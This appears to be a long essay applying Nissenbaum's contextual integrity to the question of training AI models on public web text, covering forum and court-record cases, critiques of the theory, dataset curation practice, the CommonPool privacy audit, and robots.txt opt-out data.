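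Some of the decline might have happened without ChatGPT. Ibrahim and Zaki tested for this problem on Reddit by comparing 26 communities that give factual advice, on subjects such as law and personal finance, with 90 hobby communities, where a chatbot is a poorer substitute for other members. Their estimate was, in essence:

effect of ChatGPT = change in advice communities − change in hobby communities

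Ibrahim and Zaki compared posting from December 2021 to May 2022 with posting in the same months a year later. Posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the results ruled out a fall of more than 3.4%. They also used software to detect AI-written text and found too little to hide even the smallest decline that earlier researchers had reported for Reddit.

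They then repeated the calculation for 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could not have had any effect, and found apparent effects as large as the published ones. For example, posts in communities devoted to idle curiosity fell by 18.3% after ChatGPT's release, but those communities had already been shrinking by about 18% a year. These results are a good reason to distrust simple before-and-after comparisons. They are weaker evidence of how people react to training, because the main comparison ends before Reddit licensed its posts to Google and OpenAI.

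The evidence that Wikipedia has lost readers is clearer than the evidence that it has lost editors. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, reported that human page views were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024, and attributed the fall to generative AI and AI search summaries (Pew Research Center). The foundation warned that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*.

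Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, compared recent popular articles that GPT-3.5 could imitate closely with others it could not. Among articles up to six months old, monthly views of the closely imitated ones fell by about 29,000 relative to the others. The difference in edits was too small to distinguish reliably from chance. Much of the gap in views arose because the other articles gained attention.

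Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) studied a longer period in *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* and found little evidence that language models had changed the existing trends in participation on English Wikipedia. But edit counts might not show a change in who does the writing. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) notes that a growing share of new Wikipedia articles contains AI-generated text.

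### Four cases

When volunteers write a Wikipedia biography of a living scientist, they write it for anyone interested, under a licence that allows commercial reuse with credit. A chatbot that repeats the article without credit breaks part of that norm, but it helps to spread knowledge, which is the purpose of an encyclopedia. The scientist is also unlikely to be harmed by another account of her published research. Training on the article seems justified, unless losing readers eventually leaves Wikipedia without the editors who keep it accurate.

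An answer on Stack Overflow is harder to judge. Its author expected strangers to use it, and programmers are among the people who benefit most from models that write code. But people can reasonably disagree about what the site is for. A chatbot may do better than the site at helping programmers who are stuck, but if the site's purpose is to build a public library of checked answers, a chatbot hinders it, because nobody else can read or correct what the chatbot tells one user in private. The site's votes, comments and archive fit the purpose of building a library better.

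Even so, leaving these answers out of the training data might not save the library, because a model trained on software manuals and open code would still answer many of the same questions and draw people away. Training on the answers therefore seems narrowly justified, although better evidence that it causes the decline could reverse that conclusion.

The court record concerns a tenant whose landlord tried to evict her and lost. She did not choose to publish anything. When courts kept such records on paper, a stranger had to visit the courthouse to read hers. Nissenbaum argues that an evaluator can compare the five parameters before and after the records went online. This is her reply to defenders of online records, who sometimes argue that nothing has changed because "public is public".

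Open courts let people learn the law and check that judges apply it fairly, which justifies training a model on the judge's reasoning but not on the tenant's identity. A model that has learned from the reasoning can help with both purposes, and other tenants would benefit. The tenant's name and address add very little to either. If a chatbot can connect her with the case, another landlord may refuse to rent to her even though she won, and tenants who expect this may hesitate to defend themselves in court. A journalist investigating a biased judge might need the parties' names, but that is a better reason to keep the names of companies and officials than the names of private tenants.

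The case for training a commercial chatbot is weakest for the post on the support forum. The woman was writing for people with her illness, and if the post were exposed, the person she was hiding her illness from could learn of it. Members who fear such exposure may say less or stay away, as frightened patients do, and the forum would fail at its purpose.

There is no good evidence yet that this happens. Ibrahim and Zaki studied 29 Reddit communities for people seeking support with problems such as grief, but did not interpret the difference between these and the advice communities, because the two groups were already diverging before ChatGPT. Many members also post knowing that search engines can find their posts. But the presumption favours the norm, so the developer has to supply the evidence. It could show that a model trained without such posts gives depressed users noticeably worse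 help, and that published memoirs or volunteers' accounts cannot make up the difference.

| Text | Verdict for a commercial chatbot | Fact that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia article | Justified | Its authors wrote it to spread knowledge to anyone |
| Programmer's answer | Narrowly justified | Excluding it might not stop the decline of the site |
| Court record | Justified for the judge's reasoning, but not for the tenant's identity | Open justice rarely requires a chatbot to identify a private tenant |
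| Support-forum post | Not justified on present evidence | Its author wrote for fellow sufferers, and exposure could cause her serious harm |

### Research, commerce and surveillance

The verdicts depend on the developer's purpose. Unsplash also released a dataset for research only, and Peukert and colleagues found no comparable reaction among the photographers in it. This suggests that purpose affected the photographers' behavior, though they may also have paid less attention to the research release. In contrast, the ChatGPT users in Tran and colleagues' survey rated sharing their conversations much the same whatever the purpose.

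A research purpose could justify using the support-forum post. Suppose a university trained a model to study why antidepressants stop working, kept the weights to itself and published only general findings. The members might benefit from the results, and the woman's husband would be much less likely to learn anything. But the university would have to keep to that purpose. A university's involvement is not enough protection by itself, since a university also produced MegaFace, the collection of faces that included children's pictures from Flickr.

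Good intentions alone do not justify a new use. Orrù describes Samaritans Radar, an app that alerted Twitter users when someone they had chosen to monitor seemed suicidal. It was meant to help people in distress, but its operators withdrew it within days after widespread criticism. The tweets were already public, but the app added a judgement about the writer's mental health and sent it to whoever was monitoring them, even someone who might wish the writer harm.

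Most of the favourable verdicts would not hold if the same information were used for surveillance. A company could use court records to help landlords reject tenants who had once contested an eviction, which would punish people for using the courts. An employer could search programmers' old questions for signs of incompetence, and people would then be reluctant to ask basic questions in public. The verdict on the encyclopedia article changes least, because it was already meant for every reader, but combining it with other sources to find out where the scientist lives would be a new flow that needs its own justification.

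The philosopher Thomas Ploug has proposed that people should have a right not to be profiled by AI from public data unless they consent. Orrù objects that people cannot exercise this right if they do not know who is profiling them, perhaps years after they posted. A limit on what landlords' screening companies may do with court records would help the tenant more than a right to refuse companies she has never heard of.

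## What can the theory say when norms are missing or disputed?

The verdict against training on the support-forum post depended on a norm that the forum's members supposedly share, and on a presumption in favour of that norm. Some critics of contextual integrity doubt that anyone can identify such norms, especially for a practice as new as training. Others doubt that identifying one would show what a developer ought to do.

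### The authority of existing practice

Many philosophers since David Hume have denied that a description of how people behave can establish how they should behave. Orrù reports that critics accuse Nissenbaum of overlooking this, citing James Rule and the more sympathetic Marcel Becker as leading examples. Forum members may expect visitors to be discreet, but a developer may ask why this fact about the members obliges it to respect their expectation.

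Nissenbaum can answer that a norm creates only a presumption, which an evaluator then tests against interests, values and purposes. Similarly, a doctor who keeps to a drug's customary dose assumes that earlier doctors had reasons for it, not that custom makes it correct, and she will change it if she finds better evidence.

Rule (2019), in *Contextual Integrity and its Discontents*, objected to this evaluation as well, because he doubted that reasonable observers would agree on a context's values. Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, develops the point with Nissenbaum's example of American health care. Nissenbaum takes its purpose to be health, but much of the system operates as a market, so someone else could argue that it values efficient diagnosis and getting new drugs on sale quickly. Rule concluded that such evaluations are more likely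 to offer "friendly persuasion" than uniquely right answers.

The support forum's owner could argue in this way that the forum exists to earn money, so selling posts to a developer serves its purpose. Becker suggests a better way to identify purposes, using the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's distinction between internal and external goods. Chess players can gain money or fame by cheating or by doing something else, but they can achieve excellent chess only by playing well. Money is likewise external to the forum, while mutual support among people with depression is internal to it. This is a good answer to the owner, but it does not settle every disagreement. Some members may write only for one another, while others also hope to teach the public about depression and might welcome a chatbot that learned from their posts.

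A presumption for existing norms can also leave bad norms unexamined. Prégent cites the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's worry about technology that reinforces historical injustices. Suppose a company's staff never discuss their pay, and this secrecy hides that the women earn less. New payroll software that keeps salaries secret breaks no norm, so nothing prompts an evaluator to examine it. Orrù would give legislators a larger role in changing norms, including by making them more protective. Orrù thinks it matters that European law has taught people that cookies should not be the default, even though companies mostly design cookie notices to nudge people into accepting.

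### Norms borrowed from another context

When a practice is too new to have its own norms, Nissenbaum has sometimes looked for them in a similar setting. To judge whether search companies should track what people look up, she compared web search with a public library, where librarians keep readers' records confidential. She concluded that search companies should keep people's search records confidential too.

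Prégent objects that library norms get their authority from having developed in libraries to serve the purposes of libraries, so by the theory's own reasoning they have no such authority elsewhere. An evaluator could also have chosen newspapers or magazines, which likewise make knowledge publicly available but have norms of openness. Even an evaluator who chose libraries would have to decide which norm prevails there. After the attacks of September 2001, the USA Patriot Act gave the government access to borrowing records, and an evaluator worried about terrorism might have considered that the prevailing norm. Diamantis (2025), in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, adds that a library may ask for identification before issuing a card, so by the same comparison Google might be entitled to demand a driving licence before each new user's first search.

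Comparisons of training with reading, searching or copying have the same weakness. Prégent would forbid evaluators to use any norms from a second context. They could not judge a chatbot by the norms of libraries, but they could still judge the copying of the woman's post by the norms of the forum it came from.

Prégent also argues, more ambitiously, that some technologies disrupt a context's norms and values so severely that there is no baseline for judging them until new norms and values settle. The examples include civil aviation, the contraceptive pill and the World Wide Web. On this view, contextual integrity could evaluate such technologies only in retrospect. If generative AI is one of them, the theory cannot guide developers while they decide what to train on.

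Nissenbaum concedes that an evaluator sometimes cannot find a relevant entrenched norm, but she maintains that rival theories of privacy do no better in those cases. The evaluator can also assess interests, values and purposes directly, without first identifying a norm. Prégent replies that disruptive technology unsettles values as well as norms.

For the support forum, this seems exaggerated. Chatbots have changed where people look for advice, but members still come to the forum to help one another, and exposure can still harm them. Prégent acknowledges that there is no clear threshold for when a technology is disruptive enough. Without one, a developer could escape evaluation by claiming that its product is disruptive.

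### Communities that disagree

Orrù also reports the complaint that Nissenbaum assumes people in a context agree about its norms. Speakers at the June 2026 symposium on contextual integrity presented some evidence that they often don't. According to Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, in a survey of 500 people about 96 scenarios involving language models, judgements varied substantially between individuals as well as between contexts. Another speaker, Alex Chanhou Lou, described how scholars in China have adapted the theory, partly by asking whether privacy is an individual right or a value that belongs to wider social relationships.

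A developer can handle differences between communities by including sites whose members accept training and leaving out sites whose members object. Disagreement within a community is harder to handle. If 60 members of the support forum accept training and 40 object, a developer could train only on the 60 members' posts, but those posts will quote and discuss what the other 40 wrote.

A vote would not settle the norm either, since a rule that patients dislike, such as the reporting of certain diseases, can still serve the purposes of health care. In *Position*, their 2025 critique of research on language models, Yan Shvartzshnaider and Vasisht Duddu suggest that consensus on norms might require deliberation among experts such as academics, government representatives and industry professionals. Their examples do not include the forum's members, who know best what they expect of one another.

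Sometimes deliberation will fail, and an evaluator should then admit that there is no shared norm. The presumption would favour nobody, and the verdict would depend entirely on interests, values and purposes. This makes the theory less distinctive, but the evaluator can still assess harm. A sentence that could end the woman's marriage is dangerous to her even if the forum has never agreed on a rule about it.

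### Can a breach become the norm?

Suppose the norms of 2015 did not allow training on forum posts, but developers did it anyway, and by 2035 everyone takes it for granted. An evaluator in 2035 might find an entrenched norm that permits it. The legal scholar Lisa Austin, whom Prégent cites, raised a similar problem about surveillance. Once people are used to cameras in public places, a theory that takes existing norms as its benchmark has trouble explaining what is wrong with the cameras.

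Diamantis expects companies to exploit this if courts ever adopt contextual integrity as a legal standard. Wrongly allowing a practice does more lasting damage than wrongly forbidding it, because a company can alter a forbidden practice slightly and try again, while users cannot easily bring the same case twice. Meanwhile, people get used to the allowed practice, and the next court starts from what they are used to. Even if judges made both kinds of mistake equally often, privacy would gradually shrink.

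Nissenbaum's defenders can reply that people may get used to a practice without accepting it as a norm, as has happened with spam. The developer in 2035 would have to show that people regard training as legitimate. Even then, an evaluator could reject the norm because it harms those people or defeats the forum's purposes.

This reply is sound, but by 2035 the members would have to justify their objection, whereas in 2015 the developer had to justify training. When there is little evidence on either side, as with the support forum, this shift in the burden of argument could decide the case.

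It also matters which year's norms apply to an old post. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu say an analysis uses a snapshot of norms, which leaves open whether to take the snapshot when somebody writes the post or when a crawler copies it. The date of writing seems fairer, because the woman relied on the norms of that time when she decided what to reveal. Using that date would protect old posts from changes in the norms, but not posts written after training on public posts had become familiar.

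### Acceptance without a choice

People may also go along with a practice because they have little choice. The high-school students whom Chanenson and Chetty interviewed tended to assume that any software their school had adopted was safe, which the researchers called a "school halo effect". About half were uneasy about tools that tracked their devices or behaviour, but they had to use the software, so the students' general acceptance may have been compliance. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider also summarise a study of young people's use of ChatGPT in which practical and financial pressures led some people in Bangladesh and Saudi Arabia to share accounts. They faced what the researchers called "impossible choices" between keeping their questions private and having access to the chatbot.

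If the support forum's owner announced a deal with a developer and nearly everyone stayed, the owner might present this as a new norm, but a member who depends on the forum cannot easily leave. An evaluator can partly address this problem by describing the transmission principle accurately. It would be "as a condition of receiving support", which is a kind of compulsion, and "with the members' agreement" would be misleading. Whether that condition is fair is then a question about values.

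Members' silence would be reasonable evidence that they accepted training if they clearly knew they could opt out, could do so with one click and would lose nothing by it. Even then, some might stay in out of resignation while still thinking the practice inappropriate.

### Context gaming

A company can also influence expectations deliberately. At the symposium, Noah Apthorpe used the term "context gaming" for when an organisation shapes what users expect, or exploits cues from a familiar context, to make a questionable flow seem acceptable. It may use dark patterns, designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. For example, the support forum's owner might put "Your story helps others" beside the box where members type, and mention AI training only in a linked document. A year later, a survey might find that members consider wide sharing part of the forum's spirit.

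Apthorpe recommends combining contextual integrity with the European rule of data minimization, because the two have different weaknesses. A company that had persuaded members to accept training would still have to show it needed their nicknames and all five years of their posts. If it stated a very broad purpose to justify collecting everything, the forum's norms could count against that purpose. The combination would still miss some cases. A developer that wanted a chatbot to talk knowledgeably about depression could plausibly say it needed the posts, and members whose expectations the owner had already shaped might not object.

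Diamantis considers two other defences. Evaluators could describe a context from the point of view of the people whose information is at stake, so that Facebook would count as a place to meet friends even if its advertisers saw it differently. This would help against a company that misdescribes the context, but less against one that has changed how its users see it. Lawmakers could also prohibit some practices even if people become accustomed to them. A ban on identifying pseudonymous members of health forums would be hard to manipulate, but it would give up part of what is distinctive about contextual integrity, in which judgements depend on the particular context. Diamantis does not claim that any rival theory would protect people better overall.

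### Privacy as a restraint

Sophia Wushanley of the University of Michigan offered a different criticism at the symposium, arguing that disputes about privacy are usually about whether to stop information from moving, and that privacy is one good among several. Wushanley gives the example of a physician deciding whether to tell health authorities, or people who may have been exposed, that a patient has a disease. If telling them is appropriate, contextual integrity implies that the patient's privacy is intact. Wushanley would say that the patient loses some privacy and that public safety can justify the loss.

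Both accounts may recommend the same disclosure, but they differ on whether the patient has lost any privacy. Suppose a university has a good case for training a model on the support forum's posts to study antidepressants. The patient might find it strange to hear that she has lost no privacy. If the university admits that she has lost some, it has a reason to collect no more posts than it needs, even though the research is justified. Wushanley's account is also useful when norms are missing, because it does not require a settled norm before anyone can recognise a loss.

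The drawback of Wushanley's account is that ordinary exchanges, such as giving a landlord financial details, count as losses of privacy again. Audience members objected that information can fail to move without anyone having privacy in the relevant sense. Losing a letter in the post, for instance, does not protect its writer's rights. The account would still have to explain which restrictions on information people are entitled to, and norms are one possible answer.

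### Three rival approaches to the support forum

Thomas Ploug proposes a right not to be profiled by AI from public data without consent. This approach also avoids the need to find a norm. As Orrù explains, Ploug bases the right on the particular harms of profiling, such as social control, stigma and people stigmatising themselves. Other rights can outweigh it.

In the case of the woman on the forum, Ploug's proposal would forbid an insurer from using AI to estimate her risk of relapse from her posts. It would not directly forbid a developer from training a general chatbot on them, because adjusting a model's weights need not involve profiling her. Her consent would also do little to protect other people, since a profile of her illness might reveal something about relatives with a similar predisposition. Ploug acknowledges this problem, but Orrù finds no solution to it in the proposal.

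The German legal scholar Marion Albers distinguishes data, which are recorded signs such as the characters of a post, from information, which is what somebody understands from those signs in a particular setting. On this view, the important question is what people can learn about the woman, whatever form the data take. A model's weights have no evident meaning on their own, but they are data, and they matter to her privacy if somebody can get information about her from them.

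Orrù reports a similar argument by Stephan Schindler and Gerrit Hornung about portraits on the web. European law allows some uses of sensitive data that a person has "manifestly made public". Schindler and Hornung argue that people who post a portrait have published their appearance, but not the measurements that software can extract from it for facial recognition. They treat the need for a special technical process as evidence that people did not intend to publish those measurements.

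The woman meant to tell readers that she had depression, so a model that learned only this would have learned something she had published. Albers's distinction gives a stronger objection to a model that derives her identity or her risk of relapse. The distinction's weakness, as Orrù points out, is that people may not know what information they can extract from data until they have it. It is also unclear which technical processes should count, since training is highly technical but may extract nothing about any particular person.

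Orrù combines Albers's approach with contextual integrity. A change of context is a warning, and whoever wants to reuse the data must show convincingly that the new use fits the norms of the original context. The distinction between data and information helps decide whether it does. The developer would have to justify its use of the forum's posts first, so members would not have to find out who had copied their posts and then prove harm.

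Orrù's test is close to Nissenbaum's presumption but stricter in one respect. Nissenbaum allows a new use to break a norm if it serves important values or the context's purposes better. Orrù's test, as stated, requires the use to fit the norm, although legislators may change the norm through a democratic process. For example, an evaluator following Nissenbaum could approve the university's study of antidepressants because it might help people with depression, even if forum members expected nobody to study their posts. Under Orrù's test, the university would have to show that the forum's norms allowed research, or wait until the norms or the law changed.

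The table shows how each approach would probably judge two uses of the woman's posts.

| Approach | Training a general chatbot | Estimating her risk of relapse for an insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Nissenbaum | Not justified on present evidence, but sufficient benefits could change this | Not justified |
| Ploug | Allowed, unless it involves profiling her | Forbidden without her consent, with limited exceptions |
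| Albers | Depends on what anyone could learn about her from the model | Objectionable, because she did not mean to share this information |
| Orrù | Not allowed unless the developer shows that it fits the forum's norms | Not allowed, since it could hardly fit those norms |

All four would protect her from the insurer. They disagree about the chatbot, where the harm is less certain and the developer can point to wide benefits. Ploug's right is the easiest to apply but leaves most training unrestricted. Orrù's test protects the forum most, but it depends on the developer and the members being able to state the norms.

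### The vocabulary without the theory

Computer scientists increasingly use contextual integrity to test language models, which requires a source of norms. In *Position*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu checked nine papers that do this against Nissenbaum's four theses. Seven specified all five parameters of an information flow. But only one treated privacy as appropriate flow, while the others reduced it to something like preventing leaks, sharing as little as possible or complying with rules. None used genuine norms as its standard or mentioned evaluating whether a norm is legitimate.

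Several papers used laws instead of norms. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object that taking a stranger's photograph on a train can be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy. Similarly, HIPAA applies to bodies such as hospitals and insurers, so a chatbot could pass a HIPAA compliance test and still repeat the woman's post from the support forum. Other papers used survey answers, which record preferences that may differ from norms.

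The researchers could reply that they need a measurable standard, and that an imperfect one is better than none. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu partly agree, accepting that these tests can be useful if researchers do not claim to have preserved privacy as Nissenbaum defines it.

Their own work illustrates how hard it is to do better. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2024), in *Investigating Privacy Bias in Training Data of Language Models*, asked seven models to rate how acceptable various information flows were. They measured each model's bias as, in essence:

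bias = average distance between the model's rating and the expected rating

A score of zero would mean that the model's ratings matched the expected ratings. The formula requires someone to supply those expected ratings, and Shvartzshnaider and Duddu used averages from a survey. They noted that survey answers may not reflect norms, and that identifying norms remains an open research problem.

Asking a model what the norms are would not resolve missing or disputed norms. Every model in the study changed some of its ratings when the researchers changed only the order of the possible answers. A model's ratings may also reflect unfair practices in its training text, so even consistent ratings would not show that an information flow was legitimate.

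### Is AI a domain without norms?

Mussgnug (2024) worries in *Technology as uncharted territory* that people are too quick to declare norms missing. Those who treat AI as morally unprecedented write new principles for it and neglect the norms that doctors, journalists and scientists have already developed, often in response to past failures. Mussgnug extends contextual integrity from norms about information to professional standards in general. For example, development economists expect researchers to validate their measures of poverty, but researchers who use machine learning to estimate poverty from satellite images often don't.

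This conflicts with Prégent's view that disruptive technology can leave a context without usable norms. The disagreement is partly about where to look for norms. There may be no settled norm about what a general chatbot should say to a stranger, since it belongs to no single context. Most training data, however, come from places that already had norms when developers collected the data. Mussgnug accepts that old norms can be wrong and that new technology may be a good reason to change them, but thinks people should first find out what the norms are and why they exist.

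One of Mussgnug's examples is close to the support forum. Crisis Text Line, an American non-profit that counsels people by text message, faced criticism for sharing its users' data with a for-profit spin-off that developed AI for customer service. The spin-off's product was new, but people already expected crisis counsellors to keep conversations confidential. A developer that wants the forum's posts could correctly say that nobody has settled the norms for AI training in general. It would still have to consider what people in a support group already expect of anyone who hears their stories.

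## What would the theory ask of those who assemble training data?

Curators, who choose and filter the contents of a training dataset, can act on such expectations more easily than anyone who comes later, because removing a text from a trained model is very hard. A good place to start is the rule proposed by Brown and colleagues, to train only on text that people meant for the public. They argued that because privacy depends on context, a curator cannot turn a private text into a public one by deleting the names.

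### Why deleting names is not enough

Brown and colleagues imagine that Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob asks about custody of her children, and later texts Charlie the news. A curator who wanted to keep the divorce out of a dataset could delete everything Alice wrote, but Bob's question would still reveal it. Deleting their whole conversation would leave Bob's message to Charlie. Software might flag the word "divorce" but miss the question about custody, which reveals the divorce only to a reader who knows why people ask such questions.

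On the support forum, removing the woman's post from the dataset may likewise leave in another member's reply about how hard it must be to hide an illness from a husband.

Frequency is also a poor guide to whether information is public. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about shell companies, for over a year before publishing anything. A filter that treated widely repeated facts as public would have let their emails through.

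Deletion works best for details that have a fixed format and are unwelcome almost anywhere, such as credit card numbers. But a filter that looks for the usual pattern will miss an email address or number written out in words.

### Text meant for the public

A curator can often tell when a text is addressed to everyone. Encyclopedia articles, press releases and government reports are. A post on a forum for people with one illness has a narrower audience, and a personal blog may have either kind. Some public pages contain information about people who never chose to publish it. In a research collection of emails from the energy company Enron, Brown and colleagues found an employee sending a colleague his wife's Social Security number to arrange insurance.

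Asking people for consent would not help much. Brown and colleagues doubt that anyone can give informed consent to training, because in 2022 even specialists only partly understood what models memorize. Several people may also share one secret, and all of them would have to agree.

How much the rule excludes depends on how strictly a curator reads it. Brown and colleagues want the intention to be explicit, and hardly anyone who wrote a web page in 2012 stated one, so a strict reading leaves very little text. A looser reading, which accepts any text clearly meant for a general audience, keeps books, journalism, reference works and official documents. A model trained only on these would lose most of its examples of ordinary conversation, including people's own descriptions of being ill or out of work. It would also learn less from groups who rarely appear in print, and some writers from those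 groups want models to learn from them.

A rule of including texts meant for the general public deals mainly with one of the five parameters of contextual integrity, the recipient. Such texts may still come with conditions, since novelists publish for strangers but have human readers in mind. They may also describe people who did not publish anything, such as a former husband in a memoir. The rule therefore works better as a starting presumption than as a complete test. A curator could normally include such texts, and would need a specific reason to include anything else.

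Brown and colleagues also suggest a use for text that fails the test. A model trained on public writing could learn further from one person's private messages, as long as only that person used the resulting model. The woman on the support forum could have a writing assistant that knew about her illness without her messages reaching anyone new.

### A record for each source

A modern training dataset is too large for anyone to read, but curators can review its sources, asking what kind of place each website is and what the people there expect. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need roughly 57,000 years to read 10 trillion tokens.

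Suppose a curator is considering an imaginary gardening forum. Most of its boards give advice about plants, but on one board the regulars chat about their lives. A record based on the five parameters, with purpose added as a sixth entry, might look like this:

| Entry | Advice boards | Chat board |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Members, in passing | Members, their relatives and neighbours |
| Sender | Members, under nicknames | The same members, under the same nicknames |
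| Recipient the writers had in mind | Any gardener, including visitors from search engines | Other regulars |
| Information type | Plants, soil and pests, with a few addresses for seed swaps | Illness, bereavement, debts and family quarrels |
| Transmission principle | Open page, with advice given freely | Open page, with sympathy in return and a custom against quoting posts elsewhere |
| Purpose | Helping people to garden | Keeping one another company |
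| Evidence | Pinned rules, and answers written for visitors without accounts | A moderator's notice, and complaints after a newspaper quoted a thread |
| Opt-out signal | None, and the hosting company writes the robots.txt file | The same file |
| Decision | Include, without nicknames or contact details | Exclude |

A curator who considered only the forum's address would have to take both boards or neither. The evidence entry matters most, because without it the curator could assume whatever norm suited the project. It also lets others check the decision. For example, a member who thinks the curator has misunderstood the chat board can point to the moderator's notice.

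Such a record might take an hour to write, which is reasonable for a large forum but impossible for millions of small sites. The curator could start with the sources that supply the most text. A language model could draft the rest and people could check a sample, although models' judgements about norms have been unstable in tests. If a draft suggests that a site involves illness, children or a closed circle of readers, it seems sensible to leave the site out until a person has looked at it.

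A record is also useful only if it stays with the data. The curators of DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images, intended it for academic research and did not condone using it to train deployed models. But they released it under a licence that allows commercial use, as Hong, Hutson and colleagues noted in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025). In the terms of contextual integrity, the licence set a looser transmission principle than the one the curators described. CommonPool's predecessor, LAION-5B, came with a similar warning, but the popular image generators Midjourney and Stable Diffusion were trained on parts of it anyway.

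### What filters missed in a large dataset

CommonPool is also a good test of filtering, because its curators tried to protect the people in it. They gathered image links from Common Crawl's copies of the web from 2014 to 2022, removed material that software flagged as toxic or sexual, and used a face detector so that the download program would blur faces by default.

In April 2025, Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% of the collection, or 12.8 million images. They extracted any text in the images, ran software that looks for personal details, and checked by hand what it flagged. They found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated that the full collection contains at least 136,000 images of people's résumés.

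They also estimated that the blurring had missed at least 100 million real faces. The detector had found about 91% of faces in the curators' own comparison, but in a collection this large even a small failure rate leaves many people exposed. Anyone downloading the images can switch the blurring off. The curators also published the position of each face they had detected, which makes the faces easier to extract.

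Models trained with blurring did about as well on the curators' tests as models trained without it, so the missed faces are a reason to use a better detector rather than to give up on blurring.

The software for finding personal details in text also made many false detections, flagging random strings of digits as bank accounts or identity numbers. Deleting everything it flagged would remove harmless text, but a curator could not check billions of cases individually. Hong and colleagues also cite research suggesting that removing some personal details can lead a model to memorize others that remain.

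The résumés show why filtering should be combined with a review of sources. Someone looking for work may post a résumé online so that employers can see their name and telephone number. Filtering out the number would protect the applicant from unwanted calls, but the page would still contain a career history meant for potential employers. A curator who recognised the website as a jobs board could leave it out altogether.

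Excluding whole categories of site also misses some sensitive information. It removes forums for people with depression and social networks for children, but people mention their illnesses on gardening forums too, and parents post pictures of their children on all kinds of sites. Those who assemble training data therefore need to exclude sites where nearly everything is sensitive and use filters to catch some of the sensitive material on the rest.

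### Deleting what people have taken down

A model can keep repeating a post after its writer has deleted it. A curator can reduce this problem by checking, shortly before each training run, whether the pages in the dataset are still online, and dropping those that are not. This would also remove some text that its writers would have been happy to keep available, because some pages disappear when a company goes bankrupt or a server fails. The curator could make exceptions for material such as old government reports.

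CommonPool does part of this by accident. It consists of links, so each user has to download the images again and can't get photographs that their owners have taken down. Taking a photograph down doesn't affect copies downloaded earlier.

Removal on request puts more work on the person concerned. The platform that distributes CommonPool offers a tool for people to find and remove their own images, but they first have to know that the dataset exists and suspect that they are in it. When someone found their medical records through LAION-5B and asked for help, one of its creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible. The website was responsible for the original copy, but the dataset's creators were responsible for the new flow of information they started by giving thousands of strangers a link to it.

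### How many sites opt out, and what obeying them costs

Sites usually opt out of AI training with a line in robots.txt that names a crawler such as GPTBot. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) reports that in 2024 Longpre and colleagues found restrictive rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 websites that supplied the most text to three training datasets, but on only 3.4% of a random sample of the sites in those datasets.

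Lawenda found similarly low rates among ordinary sites two years later. In October 2026 he crawled 3,445,751 working sites in five European countries' domains, and 45,837 of them, or 1.3%, had opted out of AI training. The share ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

These figures are probably somewhat low because Lawenda took his lists of sites from Common Crawl, whose crawler stays away from sites that block it. In a random sample from the official Slovak registry, 4.30% of working sites opted out, and the Common Crawl list would have missed about a third of those opt-outs. Many opt-outs are also narrow. Among sites that blocked crawlers by name, 20% to 42%, depending on the country, named only one company's crawlers. A developer whose crawler the file doesn't name could say that it had obeyed the file, even though the owner had made it fairly clear that AI companies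 were unwelcome.

Obeying the signals seems affordable so far. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) measures what it calls the data compliance gap:

gap = performance when trained on all the data − performance when trained without sites that opted out

The paper found no significant gap and concluded that developers can train capable models while respecting robots.txt. It tested models small enough for a university budget, so the result may not hold for the largest ones. The gap could also grow as more sites opt out, especially since the sites that supply the most text opt out most often.

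*Apertus* (2025), which presents an open multilingual language model, went further than most by taking text that others had already collected and removing material from any website that had since opted out of popular AI crawlers. This removed a larger share of the English text than of the text in other languages. It also answers the common excuse that a dataset is older than the objections to it. A site owner who blocked GPTBot in 2024 could not have done so in 2016, because it did not exist yet.

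The Common Pile, a collection published in 2025, takes a stricter approach and relies on text in the public domain or under an open licence. Its curators can point to a permission for each work, which is better evidence than silence. But the permission comes from the copyright holder, not from the people the text describes.

Obeying opt-outs can also change what a model learns. Lawenda cites a study by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues in which 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. A developer who followed these files and did nothing else would end up with a less reliable selection of news. The developer would therefore have good reason to pay reputable publishers or leave out known misinformation, but not to ignore the publishers' refusal.

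### Who sets the signal?

The woman on the support forum cannot edit its robots.txt file, and the forum's owner may never have looked at it. Lawenda compared each site's file with the templates that web hosts and online shop platforms use, to find out who had written the opt-out. A platform's default setting accounted for 78% of opt-outs in the Czech Republic, 71% in Slovakia, and between 15% and 20% in each of Poland, Hungary and Germany.

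On platforms that opted their customers out by default, 60% to 95% of sites carried the opt-out signal, compared with at most 2.1% where owners had to switch it on themselves. Without the defaults, the Czech rate would fall from 3.82% to about 0.84%, close to the German rate. Lawenda calls these defaults "delegated consent" because an intermediary makes the choice for its users.

Sally-Anne Hinfey, the chief legal officer of the web-scraping company Zyte, argues in *Why Europe's new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* (2026) that regulators should therefore give these files much less weight. She points out that someone may post on a social network to reach everybody, and the platform may then adopt a policy against AI. She adds that a robots.txt file cannot be a prohibition if its absence is not consent. Zyte would benefit if this view prevailed, but Lawenda's figures support her point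 that platforms make the choice, rather than the people who post.

But if few owners switch on an opt-out that is off by default, most sites without one are also following somebody else's default. The lack of an opt-out is then as weak a sign of the owner's wishes as a Czech shop's refusal, and an even weaker sign of the wishes of people who post there. Few of the Meta users polled in Germany wanted the company to train on their data, so a default refusal may suit more posters than a default permission.

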